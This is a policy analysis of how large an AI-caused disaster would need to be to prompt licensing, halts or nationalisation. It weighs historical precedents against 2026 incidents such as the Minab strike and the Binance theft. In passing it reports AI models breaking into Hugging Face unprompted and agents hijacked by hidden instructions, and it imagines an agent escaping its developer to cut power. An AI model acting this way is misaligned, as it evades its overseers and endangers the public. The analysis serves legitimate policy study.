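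About 1,500 people died on the Titanic in 1912, and within two years governments had signed a convention on lifeboats and radio. More than 4,000 died when the Philippine ferry Doña Paz sank in 1987, probably the worst peacetime disaster at sea. But few people outside the Philippines have heard of it, and overcrowded ferries kept sinking there for years.

Selection can also make the harm needed for action look larger than it is, because historians overlook small accidents that changed some obscure rule. Birkland's list includes a California law on brick buildings that he traces to a 1983 earthquake at Coalinga, which killed hardly anyone. But such changes tend to impose little burden. For something as burdensome as licensing or a halt, famous cases probably make the necessary harm look smaller than it is. Studies that include every event, whether or not action followed, avoid this problem.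 The Eisensee and Strömberg data, in which four disasters in five got no relief, are therefore a better guide to the odds than any list of disasters that led to action.

Slow harms hardly appear on the lists. Cars had killed more than a million Americans before Congress required national safety standards for them in 1966. The surgeon general's report on smoking came out in 1964, but the FDA got the power to regulate cigarettes only in 2009, after millions more deaths. In the American gun data, ordinary homicides killed 341,112 people, more than 360 times as many as public mass shootings. None of these harms happened on one particular day, and each involved a product with a large industry or many satisfied customers behind it.

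A slow harm can become a sudden event when someone exposes it. For decades, American government researchers left hundreds of Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, untreated for syphilis so they could study the disease. A reporter revealed this in 1972, and two years later Congress passed a law on research with human subjects. A leaked file showing that an AI company had known for years about harm to its users might have the same effect.

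### What a death toll can predict

For similar events in the same country, a higher death toll makes a response more likely. An AI error that crashed an airliner with 300 people on board would almost certainly get more attention than one that crashed a small plane with three. But additional deaths seem to have less and less effect, at least in the disaster-relief data, and above some level attention is guaranteed.

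The death toll is a poor guide to what governments do with the attention a disaster receives. A high toll can make a hearing close to certain while licensing remains unlikely. It also doesn't predict whether new rules will be stricter or looser.

The claim that an AI accident with 1,000 deaths would bring licensing is therefore too vague to be right or wrong. Congress would be under immense pressure to pass whatever strong bill was ready if an AI agent ignored its instructions and 1,000 people died as a result in one American city on a quiet news day. But if hospital software recommended slightly wrong doses and 1,000 patients died over three years, statisticians would probably notice first, and the software's maker would dispute their method.

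## How clearly must the harm be traced to AI?

Suspending one AI model requires much less evidence than halting every company's models. For a suspension, it may be enough to show that the model was involved and that the harm probably would not have happened without it. A halt also requires some reason to think that other companies' models have the same fault. In 2026 AI played some part in a missile strike that killed about 120 children and in a theft of about $6.3 billion. Nobody has established that AI was necessary for either, and neither is known to have led to a rule on frontier models.

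### Four questions about the cause

"Did AI cause this?" combines four questions:

- Was an AI system involved?
- Would the harm have happened without it?
- Did the system act on its own, or did a person tell it to?
- Do other frontier models have the same fault?

When three governments blocked Grok in January 2026, they knew that it had made the fake nudes and that most of those pictures would not have existed without it. Users had asked for the pictures, so Grok was not acting on its own. The governments didn't need to know whether other chatbots would do the same, because they were blocking only Grok. To stop a whole class of products, officials usually need a feature the products share, such as the type of virus used in the gene-therapy trials of 2003.

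Whether the AI acted on its own mainly affects who gets the blame. People can blame a hacker or a general who gave the order, but if a model did something nobody had asked for, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face, its developer is the obvious one to blame.

Suspending one model requires less proof than stopping them all, partly because it costs less. An order makes sense when the probability that officials are right about the cause is greater than the order's cost divided by the harm it would prevent if they are right. If suspending one model for a month would cost $500 million and might prevent $10 billion of harm, any probability above 5% that the model is responsible is enough. If stopping every frontier model for a year would cost $300 billion and might prevent $500 billion of harm, officials would have to be more than 60% sure, and about many models. Politicians seldom do this calculation,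 but an industry that stands to lose $300 billion will pay for far more experts to dispute the cause than a company that stands to lose $500 million.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the strike killed 156 civilians, including 120 children. A United Nations mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children. Either total is about twenty times the toll at Tumbler Ridge.

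American planners used the Maven Smart System, AI targeting software made by Palantir. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises what officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review told Bloomberg. Military databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, although walls had separated the school from the neighbouring base by about 2017. The site went into Maven with other candidates, and the software recommended striking it on the first day. Some users expected Maven to detect outdated records, though it isn't clear why. The officials listed overreliance on Maven as one of three failures, along with bad intelligence and old satellite images. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

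It is much less clear that the children would have lived if the military had not used AI. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that former military officials and others familiar with the campaign attributed the mistake to people. The compound would have been on a target list that analysts had built over decades. An AI system that compared satellite images, or just searched the internet, might have found the school, which had its own website. One analyst had noticed changes at the site by 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

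On the other hand, Maven cut the work on target lists from hours to minutes. That helped the military hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, a pace that left less time for checks. The Pentagon had also cut its civilian-harm staff by about 90%, and none of the remaining staff reviewed the site before the launch. The outdated record was probably the root cause of the error, and the software probably made people less likely to catch it. But militaries also make such errors without AI. O'Connor recalls that an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, and that investigators blamed an overwhelmed crew.

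Nobody has published evidence that Maven acted on its own. Retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026), and Bloomberg's sources also described software that informed human decisions.

The public could not easily settle on one AI company to blame either. Anthropic's Claude was running inside Maven, but the company's chief executive said in June that he did not know what role it had played (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*). Outlook India's *US Military Deployed Elon Musk’s Grok AI For Iran Airstrikes* reports that the Pentagon has used Grok in the Maven project too.

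Newer models might make a similar mistake. In later simulated trials by Vals AI, which evaluates models, Claude Opus 5.5 marked an Iranian primary school as a military target 69% to 72% of the time, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026). A result for one model can't show that its competitors have the same weakness, or what an older system did in February.

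The Pentagon held most of the evidence and had good reason to keep it private. Some of its staff knew within hours that an American missile had hit the school, but in March President Trump said he thought Iran had done it. Officials told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's report had been nearly complete for months, and in October they said Pentagon leaders planned to withhold it until after the midterm elections. It was still unpublished on 26 November. OpenAI, by contrast, admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face break-in five days after the victim announced it.

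Minab did get political attention. In March, 46 Senate Democrats and more than 120 House Democrats wrote to the Pentagon, and the House members asked whether AI had identified the school as a target, according to Air Force Times. In June, Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell 2026) found that the Senate's proposals still left important gaps in protecting civilians.

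Congress was still working on the defence bill in early December. Kelly's provision covers how the armed forces use AI and would not stop a company from training or releasing a model. The quickest known fix added more AI, in the form of a Maven feature from Palantir that looks for inconsistent intelligence. This was discouraging for people who had hoped that such a disaster would restrain AI.

### The Binance theft

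In late October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed North Korea (The Record, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, 2026). Binance's own investigation described months of preparation, in which the attackers held sham job interviews and hijacked an AI tool.

Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that Binance's own AI tool was the only new element in the theft, and that the other steps needed no AI. An earlier theft supports his argument. In February 2025 the FBI blamed the same North Korean group for stealing about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, and no hijacked AI tool is known to have helped in that theft. Without the tool, the Binance thieves might have needed longer or taken less, but they probably would still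 have found a way to steal.

| | Minab | Binance | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was AI involved? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Would it have happened without AI? | Disputed | Quite possibly | No, the models were the intruders |
| Did the AI act on its own? | No sign of it | No, hackers directed it | Yes |
| Do other frontier models have the same fault? | Unknown | Possibly | Possibly |

The Binance theft might be a stronger argument for broad action than it first appears. Security researchers have shown that attackers can hijack agents built on many companies' models, for example by hiding instructions in text the agents read. If the thieves used such a method, the weakness extends well beyond one exchange. But North Korea was much easier to blame than a software weakness, and Binance could fix its own tool. No government is known to have changed its AI rules because of the theft.

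### What the dispute over COVID-19 did to the response

Uncertainty about the cause of a disaster can weaken the response, even when millions die. The COVID-19 pandemic caused between 15 million and 35 million extra deaths, and the origin of the virus is still in dispute. A World Health Organization expert group said in June 2025 that the evidence favoured a jump from animals, but that it could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not shared the information the group needed. American intelligence agencies disagree about the origin, and most have low confidence in their conclusions.

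Governments should restrict the trade in live wildlife if the virus that causes Covid-19 came from animals, and risky research on viruses if it came from a laboratory. Opponents of either measure can point to the other explanation. Governments have instead put most of their effort into measures that would help whatever the origin, such as the Pandemic Agreement of 2025, which covers the sharing of virus samples and medical supplies. Even that agreement took more than three years to negotiate, has no direct means of enforcement and does not include the United States. The dispute over the origin was only one reason for the weak response, since countries were also exhausted and competing for vaccines.

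In April 2025 the White House published a web page presenting a laboratory leak as the true origin of COVID-19. Less than three weeks later, Trump ordered a pause in funding for dangerous virus research. Scientists had not settled the question, but the officials who controlled the grants had accepted one answer. Attribution in politics therefore depends on who believes an explanation as well as on the strength of the evidence.

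If it were disputed whether AI had caused a disaster, governments would probably choose similarly neutral measures. They could protect hospital computers or stockpile vaccines without deciding whether an AI model was to blame, and the AI companies would have no reason to object.

### Which incidents the reporting rules would miss

Officials can't trace a harm to AI if they never hear about it. The European Union's AI Act and California's law on frontier models, SB 53, both require companies to report certain incidents, so how those laws define an incident affects what officials learn.

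Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, wrote eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response. They ask whether:

- AI was a cause
- existing rules exclude the field, as they often do for military uses
- the incident is so alarming that officials should hear of it before any harm is confirmed
- it belongs to a pattern of incidents with the same root cause
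- the harm is severe
- it is spreading across borders
- it does permanent damage that affects other countries
- it was a near miss that exposed a wider weakness

The researchers then applied these steps to ten incidents, asking what evidence was available at each step and how the result would change if the facts were slightly different. Five incidents qualified for escalation, two for an alert and three for neither. One of those three was an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin, in which AI's involvement was unconfirmed. Another was Israel's reported use of AI to identify targets, which the criteria excluded because it was military. They would presumably exclude Minab for the same reason.

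The third matches the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The researchers treated the AI there as a missed chance to detect the danger rather than a cause. But they wrote before Mother Jones published details of the alleged conversations, so the same incident might get a different result now.

These results describe the researchers' own criteria. Their separate analysis of the European and Californian rules finds several kinds of incident that those rules could miss:

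| Kind of incident | Why the rules could miss it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Danger without confirmed harm | Most definitions require harm | A thief copies a model, but nobody has been hurt yet |
| Many small harms | The rules assess incidents one at a time | Grok's sexual images, about 6,700 an hour at the peak |
| Moderate harm | California's thresholds are more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | A data breach that causes distress among 10,000 users |
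| Continuous harm | The rules expect an event with a beginning | Roughly 500,000 ChatGPT users a week who show signs of conditions such as psychosis |

The harm requirement is the most serious of these gaps. A developer may see its model help someone with a weapon but be unable to find out whether that person built it. Countries must report a single case of smallpox to the World Health Organization immediately, and Gomez and colleagues want a similar rule for the most alarming AI incidents. California already has one such rule, for models that deceive their developers to get around controls. For ongoing harm, Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which expect some fraud and raise an alarm when losses exceed a set level.

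Exceeding California's thresholds doesn't guarantee a report either. Minab and Binance both exceeded them, but the law excludes lawful activity by the federal government and harm to which a frontier model did not materially contribute. A company would therefore have to decide the disputed question of whether its model materially contributed before it knew whether it had to report, and it would have an obvious interest in deciding that the model had not.

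Ten incidents are too few to show how often the reporting rules would fail, and other researchers might judge some of them differently. Officials can also learn of incidents in other ways, such as through the lawsuits over chatbots and suicide. Reporting rules matter most for incidents that only the developer can see.

### An epidemic that may have involved AI

Suppose a new respiratory disease appears in two port cities in March, and by June it has killed 6,000 people in eleven countries. Some geneticists think the virus looks engineered, but others say it could be natural. Police then arrest a former laboratory worker whose notes describe a plan to release it. He paid for a popular chatbot and downloaded a free model, but he has deleted his conversations and refuses to talk.

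The chatbot's developer searches its records and finds nothing. It keeps older conversations only if its filters flagged them as dangerous, so either the man asked nothing dangerous or the filters failed. The downloaded model left no records with anyone else. Experts also disagree about whether someone with his training would have needed help.

Officials might put the chance that he released the virus at 80%. If he did, they might think it 50% likely that an AI model helped him, and if one did, 40% likely that he would have failed without it. The chance that AI made the difference is then

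0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.16

or 16%. If the help was equally likely to have come from either model, the figure for the chatbot is 8%. With the costs assumed earlier, that would justify suspending the chatbot for a month but fall far short of the 60% needed for a halt. Suspending the chatbot would do nothing about the downloaded model.

Government testers could still find out whether other models have the same fault, because they don't need to know what the suspect did. If they asked six leading models for similar help and four gave it, the public would learn that the fault was common across the industry, which would be frightening. But the companies would reply that nobody had shown that a model contributed to any of the deaths. Congress would probably hold hearings and might pay for vaccines or tighten the rules for laboratories. Some of any vaccine money would go to AI companies that offered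 to help with the design.

The outcome could be very different if the developer found weeks of conversations in which its chatbot had guided him, and gave them to the police. The death toll would be the same, but officials could name the model, describe what it did and point to four others that would do it too.

### When governments act before they know the cause

Governments sometimes act before a cause is proven. In March 1996 Britain announced that ten people had developed a new form of a fatal brain disease, and that eating infected beef was the most likely explanation. A week later the European Union banned all exports of British beef. In 2019 the FAA grounded the 737 MAX because its two crashes might have had the same cause, although it had let the plane keep flying after the first.

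Uncertainty about the cause can even make an order broader. By September 2019, hundreds of Americans had suffered serious lung injuries after vaping, and around ten had died. Nobody knew which product was responsible, so the governor of Massachusetts used emergency powers to ban the sale of all vaping products for four months. In November, federal scientists identified a likely cause, an additive found mainly in illegal cannabis cartridges. That month the state permanently banned flavoured vapes and flavoured tobacco, which campaigners had already wanted, but the ban did little about the additive.

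If an unidentified AI agent shut down several hospitals, officials with similar powers might stop every company's agents until they knew whose it was. These precedents are encouraging for people who want a halt, but in each one officials already had the power to act and agreed on what kind of product to suspect, and the public had alternatives to it. In the epidemic, officials would still be arguing about whether AI was involved.

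After Three Mile Island, the NRC stopped licensing new reactors before it knew whether they might fail in the same way. If AI models needed licences, officials could also stop issuing them while testing whether other models shared a fault.

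## What has led governments to take over private industries?

A government has to run an industry it nationalizes, whereas a halt leaves the industry with its owners. Perhaps for that reason, accidents have seldom led to a takeover unless there was also a war, an insolvency or a military use for the industry. The attacks of 11 September 2001 led directly to a takeover, but only of airport passenger screening, a badly paid job that the airlines were glad to give up. In 2026 the Pentagon threatened to force Anthropic to supply its models, and President Trump talked about owning part of the AI industry. Neither followed a mass-casualty accident or ended in a takeover.

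### Airport screening

In 2001 US airlines were responsible for screening their own passengers, and they hired security firms to do it cheaply. Pay often started at about $6 an hour, and many screeners left within months. The September 11 hijackers probably carried short knives, which federal rules allowed on board, so the screeners may not have broken any rules.

In October 2001 the Senate voted 100 to 0 to make airport screeners federal employees. House Republicans preferred private firms under federal supervision and defeated the Senate's version by four votes. The two chambers compromised, and President Bush signed the Aviation and Transportation Security Act on 19 November, 69 days after the September 11 attacks killed nearly 3,000 people. A new agency, the Transportation Security Administration, had a year to put federal screeners into more than 400 airports.

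The government took over the security firms' work without buying the firms, which lost their contracts. It didn't take over the airlines, although several were close to bankruptcy. Congress had already offered them $5 billion in cash and up to $10 billion in loan guarantees.

The closest AI parallel would be for the government to take over safety testing but leave the companies in private hands, roughly as the SAFE AI Act would.

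### Railtrack

Railtrack, a private company, owned Britain's railway tracks, signals and stations. On 17 October 2000 a cracked rail broke under an express train at Hatfield, north of London, and four people died. Railtrack had left maintenance to contractors and didn't know how many other rails had similar cracks, so it imposed more than 1,200 speed restrictions, which disrupted trains for months. Repairs and compensation cost about £580 million, and the company was also overspending on a major upgrade of another line.

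Railtrack asked the government for more money. In October 2001 the transport secretary, Stephen Byers, refused and asked the High Court to put the company into railway administration, an insolvency procedure under the Railways Act 1993 that keeps trains running. A year later Network Rail, a company with government backing and no shareholders, bought it. Railtrack's shareholders got about £2.50 a share. Thousands of them sued, claiming that ministers had engineered the collapse, and lost.

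Railtrack's insolvency, which the Hatfield crash helped to cause, was decisive in the government's takeover. The death toll can't explain the takeover, because Railtrack had stayed private after a crash at Ladbroke Grove in London killed 31 people a year before Hatfield. Hatfield was worse for the company because the same fault could be anywhere on the network.

### The railways in 1917

After the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, its railways jammed. Loaded freight cars waited near eastern ports, coal ran short in the cities, and competition law limited how much rival railways could share trains and tracks. President Wilson took control of the railways on 28 December, under a 1916 army funding law that let the president take over transport systems in wartime.

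The railways' owners kept their shares, and Congress guaranteed them their average income from the three years before the takeover. The government returned the railways in March 1920, despite a union campaign for permanent public ownership.

War was the deciding factor. Accidents on American railways killed around 10,000 people a year in this period, counting workers and people walking on the tracks, but had never led to a takeover.

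### Atomic energy

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a new civilian commission ownership of practically all the country's fissionable material (uranium and plutonium that can fuel a bomb) and the plants that made it. There was hardly any private industry to take over, because the government had built the plants during the war and hired companies to run them, as it continued to do afterwards.

Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 to keep a decisive weapon away from other countries and out of private hands. The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki had killed well over 100,000 people, but Congress wasn't responding to those deaths as it might to an accident. For private companies, the act amounted to a halt on building reactors, while the government went on making bombs. In 1954 Congress let companies own reactors under licence, so the licensing system that officials used after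 Three Mile Island began as a relaxation of state ownership.

| Case | What the government took | Power used | Decisive cause | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways, 1917 | Operating control | Wartime clause in an existing law | War | 26 months |
| Atomic energy, 1946 | Materials and plants | New law | Military value | Until 1954 for reactors |
| Railtrack, 2001 | The company, through insolvency | Existing law and a court order | Insolvency | Still in public hands |
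| Airport screening, 2001 | A job, but no companies | New law | Attack | Still federal at most airports |

Each takeover rested on a statute. In April 1952, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills without statutory authority to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him within two months. The Defense Production Act originally allowed the president to requisition property, but Congress let that part lapse in 1953. Some older laws still let a president take over transport in wartime, or a plant that refuses certain military orders. Nobody has tried to apply them to an AI company.

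### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to remove its limits on military use and accept a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the limits but kept its bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Amodei, the company's chief executive, said that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law was written without AI's surveillance capabilities in mind.

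On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Amodei three days to agree. Hegseth said that otherwise the Pentagon would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

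Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. But the military had six months to phase Claude out and was still using it when the war on Iran began on 28 February.

In early March, the Pentagon formally labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two procurement laws instead of invoking the Defense Production Act, which it had threatened to use. Anthropic challenged each label in a different court.

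On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that officials had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising them. She found that Anthropic could not access a model once the military had installed it, and that no law allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from all dealings with the company. But the ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

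The government won the other case on 25 September, when a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude by two votes to one, under a broader law from 2018. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority thought it was enough that the Pentagon would need new versions of Claude and that Anthropic shapes each one through training. It did not require any bad intent. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

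The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree, because it had reversed similar rulings before.

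So far, Anthropic has kept its limits and its independence but lost its Pentagon business. The Pentagon has shown that it can exclude a company, but it is still unclear whether it can use the Defense Production Act to make one supply a model on terms the company has never offered to anyone.

Other officials worked with Anthropic during much of the dispute. Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's case against the company and later became a vice chair of the SI Force, told Amodei on 4 March that they were "very close" to a deal. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, the National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos for offensive hacking in June, possibly with Anthropic staff working inside the agency.

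### Proposals for federal stakes

Talk of public ownership in 2026 was mostly about who should profit from AI. In June, Trump suggested a "partnership" with AI companies, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) describes a proposed "Public Wealth Fund". OpenAI would donate shares to the fund, but Anthropic was not taking part.

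Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had reportedly suggested the donation. By July he wanted every leading AI company to give the government 5% of its shares, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026), which cites the Financial Times. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a tax that large AI companies would pay with 50% of their stock.

No AI company was publicly known to have given the government shares under these proposals by early December, and Congress had not passed Sanders's tax. A voluntary deal would still be fairly easy. In August 2025 the chipmaker Intel agreed to give the government about 10% of its shares in return for $8.9 billion, mostly from grants it had won but not yet received.

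A 5% stake would not normally let officials stop a model's release. They would need special rights, like the "golden share" the government got in U.S. Steel in 2025, which lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters abroad. Without such rights, a stake might make a halt less likely. Transformer put Anthropic's valuation in June at $900 billion, so a 5% stake would be worth $45 billion. A government holding several such stakes would lose a lot of money by stopping the industry.

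### Would officials rather own a dangerous model than stop it?

Suppose an AI agent escapes from its developer and cuts off power in four states. The accident would frighten the public, but it would also show generals that the model can disable a power grid. A halt would mean giving up that ability while China might still be developing it. If the government took over the company, it could keep the model as a weapon while promising to control it. The accident might therefore be more likely to lead to a takeover than a halt, much as Congress in 1946 kept the bomb and excluded private owners.

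This argument is plausible for accidents that reveal a military use, such as hacking or designing weapons. It doesn't apply to a chatbot that encourages suicide or hospital software that recommends the wrong dose, because those failures have no military use.

The best reply to the case for nationalization is that the government can get what it wants by contract. Private companies build America's fighter jets, and they ran its atomic plants even under the state monopoly. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, OpenAI was ready to supply the Pentagon instead. A forced purchase of one leading AI company could cost the government around a trillion dollars. If the researchers then resigned, the government would be left with computers and a model that would be out of date within months.

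But a contract works well only when there are several good suppliers. If one company were far ahead and refused to cooperate, the Pentagon could not simply switch to another. A contract also doesn't stop a developer from selling a similar model to other customers, and the 1946 monopoly was created in large part to keep others from having the bomb. The appeals court's point about new versions also matters, because a military that depends on a company's next model has reason to want its own staff involved in the training, even if it doesn't want to own the company.

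The contract argument is stronger because several companies are competing at the frontier in late 2026. If an accident revealed a militarily useful capability, officials would probably demand more access before they considered nationalization.

### Which events could lead to partial or full control?

Placing government staff inside a company is the easiest form of control to imagine. A second break-in like the one at Hugging Face, or the theft of a frontier model by foreign spies, might be enough to prompt it, even if nobody died. The company might well accept the staff to avoid something worse, and the SAFE AI Act would make the arrangement compulsory.

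A military crisis is more likely than an accident to lead to mandatory access. If a war with a major power were close, a president could use the Defense Production Act to put the military's orders ahead of other customers'. If a company objected, judges would probably be less sympathetic than in peacetime. When the appeals court refused in April to suspend the Pentagon's label, it weighed the financial risk to one company against interfering with the military during a war.

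A government could acquire shares in a company through a friendly deal, without any disaster, or through a rescue. The US government owned about 61% of General Motors after the company's 2009 bankruptcy and had sold its last shares by the end of 2013.

An accident could lead to full government ownership, as Hatfield did. Suppose an AI company earns $8 billion a month and spends $6 billion, mostly on data centres. Its agents corrupt the records of 300 hospitals, and eleven patients die. Engineers find the same fault in all its current models, so the company switches off most of its agents while they look for a fix. Its income falls to $3 billion a month, its costs stay the same, and its $18 billion in the bank lasts six months. When the money runs out, the hospitals, several banks and part of the army still can't work without its remaining models.

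Even so, the government might not have to buy the company, because a richer AI company might buy it instead. In Railtrack's case, nobody else owned a national rail network that could replace its own. Insolvency would be much more likely to lead to public ownership if the fault affected the whole industry and no company could afford to buy another.

War could lead to a takeover more directly, particularly if officials came to see frontier AI as a weapon that no private company should hold. Even then, they might take control of the companies without taking their shares, as Wilson did. That would give them immediate control of the models and data centres, and Congress could settle compensation later.

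## What size of AI event would be enough?

An AI event might not have to kill anyone to get a model suspended, since the Commerce Department's letter of June 2026 followed no known injury. Under the conditions of December 2026, a federal licensing law would probably need thousands of deaths, clearly caused by AI, to become more likely than not within a year. If a licensing bill had already passed one chamber and the president was willing to sign it, 100 to 300 deaths might be enough. A halt would probably take an even larger disaster than licensing under the December 2026 conditions, plus evidence that competing models had the same fault. No death toll seems likely to cause a nationalization by itself. These estimates, and all the probabilities below, are this report's judgement.

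### The cases side by side

The ratings for visibility and attribution are rough and apply to the country that responded. The death tolls leave out perpetrators.

| Event | Deaths | Visibility | Attribution | Standing authority | Waiting bill | Main response | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antitoxin and vaccine, 1901 | 22 | Medium | Clear | No | No | Licensing | 8 months |
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937 | 105 to 107 | High | Clear | Barely | Yes | Blocking power | 8½ months |
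| Thalidomide in the US, 1962 | Up to a few dozen affected births | High | Clear | Partly | Yes | Licensing | 87 days |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | 0 | High | Clear | Yes | Not needed | Halt to new reactor licences | Weeks |
| Port Arthur, 1996 | 35 | High | Clear | No | Old proposals | Ban on a class of guns | 12 days to agree |
| Hatfield, 2000 | 4 | High | Clear | Yes | Not needed | Takeover after insolvency | 12 months |
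| September 11, 2001 | Nearly 3,000 | High | Clear | No | No | Takeover of airport screening | 69 days |
| Fukushima, response in Germany, 2011 | 0 from radiation sickness | High | Clear | Yes | Old law | Suspension, then closure | Days, then under 4 months |
| Sandy Hook, 2012 | 26 | High | Clear | No | Yes | No federal gun-control law | None |
| Lion Air, 2018 | 189 | Medium | Disputed | Yes | Not needed | No grounding | None |
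| Ethiopian Airlines, 2019 | 157 | High | Probable | Yes | Not needed | Grounding | 3 days |
| Door plug, 2024 | 0 | High | Clear part, unknown cause | Yes | Not needed | Grounding | 1 day |
| COVID-19 | At least 15 million | High | Disputed | Partly | No | US funding pause for risky research | Over 5 years |
| Death of Adam Raine, 2025 | 1 | High | Public logs, disputed cause | No | Yes | California chatbot law | 6 months |
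| Grok images, 2025–2026 | 0 | High | Clear | Yes | Not needed | Suspension in three countries | About 2 weeks |
| Tumbler Ridge, 2026 | 8 | High | Partial | No | Lapsed | Bill in committee | 10 months so far |
| Minab, 2026 | About 157 | High | Disputed | Doubtful | No | No rule on frontier models | None |
| Fable's safeguards, 2026 | 0 | Low | Clear | Doubtful | No | Suspension | Days |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | 0 | Medium | Clear | Doubtful | Yes | Nonbinding accord | About 10 weeks |
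| Binance, 2026 | 0 | Medium | Disputed | Doubtful | Yes | No known rule | None |

Fable was the fastest of the AI cases. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports that Anthropic had released the model widely only that week. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

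### The smallest successes and the largest failures

One way to look for a threshold is to compare the smallest event that produced a response with the largest similar event that did not. The table omits hearings and voluntary commitments because they are so easy to obtain.

| Response | Smallest event that produced it | Largest comparable event that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure law | No event at all (California, 2025) | Minab, about 157 deaths |
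| Suspension | Fable, Grok and the door plug, 0 deaths | Lion Air, 189 deaths |
| Licensing | 22 deaths without a waiting bill (1901), less harm with one (1962) | Las Vegas shooting, 60 deaths and no new statute |
| Halt | Three Mile Island, 0 deaths, where licences existed; Dunblane, 17 deaths, by new law | Chernobyl, 31 early deaths and many later cancers |
| Nationalization | Hatfield, 4 deaths, with an insolvency | Ladbroke Grove, 31 deaths |

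In every row, the event that failed killed more people than the one that succeeded. The death toll therefore can't be what separates them.

The other columns of the longer table explain the outcomes better. Every government that suspended a product had the power to do so, or could plausibly claim it. The licensing law that passed fastest started from a bill that already existed. Officials could blame the pilots after Lion Air and old databases after Minab. American gun owners were organised well enough to stop a popular bill.

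Twenty hand-picked cases are too few for a regression, the statistical method that would estimate how much each factor matters. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten cases of the rarer outcome for each factor. With five factors, that would mean about 50 events that led to licensing, and the table has two. A regression also couldn't give a usable estimate for standing authority. Nobody in the table suspended a product without at least a plausible power to do so, so the best-fitting effect of having that power would be infinitely large. Most of the cases are also famous, which makes action look easier than it is.

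The drug disasters are still the best guide to licensing, because they led to the kind of law that the MONITOR Act would create for AI. Scaling the 22 deaths of 1901 and the 105 of 1937 to today's American population gives about 100 and 280, which is the basis for the estimate of 100 to 300 deaths for favourable conditions.

Conditions in December 2026 were less favourable, since the licensing bill was days old, the president had rejected new regulation, and AI companies were much richer than the drug makers of the 1930s. A higher death toll may not make up for this. In Eisensee and Strömberg's data on disaster relief, a tenfold rise in deaths added only about 10 percentage points to the chance of relief. If Congress responded to AI deaths in the same way, going from 200 deaths to 2,000 might raise the chance of licensing only from 14% (estimated below) to about 24%. Deaths caused by a new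 and poorly understood technology would probably have a larger effect, because people would expect worse to follow. But the small effect in the relief data is a good reason to put the threshold in the thousands.

The closest precedents for a halt that needs a new law are the gun bans passed after shootings that killed 17 to 51 people. But no country's economy depended on those guns, and investors had not put hundreds of billions of dollars into them.

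### The numbers legislators have written down

Legislators have already had to decide how much harm counts as a catastrophe.

| Law or bill | People | Damage | What the number is for | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | "Mass casualties" | $500 million | Harms that developers would have had to guard against | Vetoed in 2024 |
| New York RAISE Act, first version | 100 killed or seriously hurt | $1 billion | Harms that could have barred a release | Replaced before it took effect |
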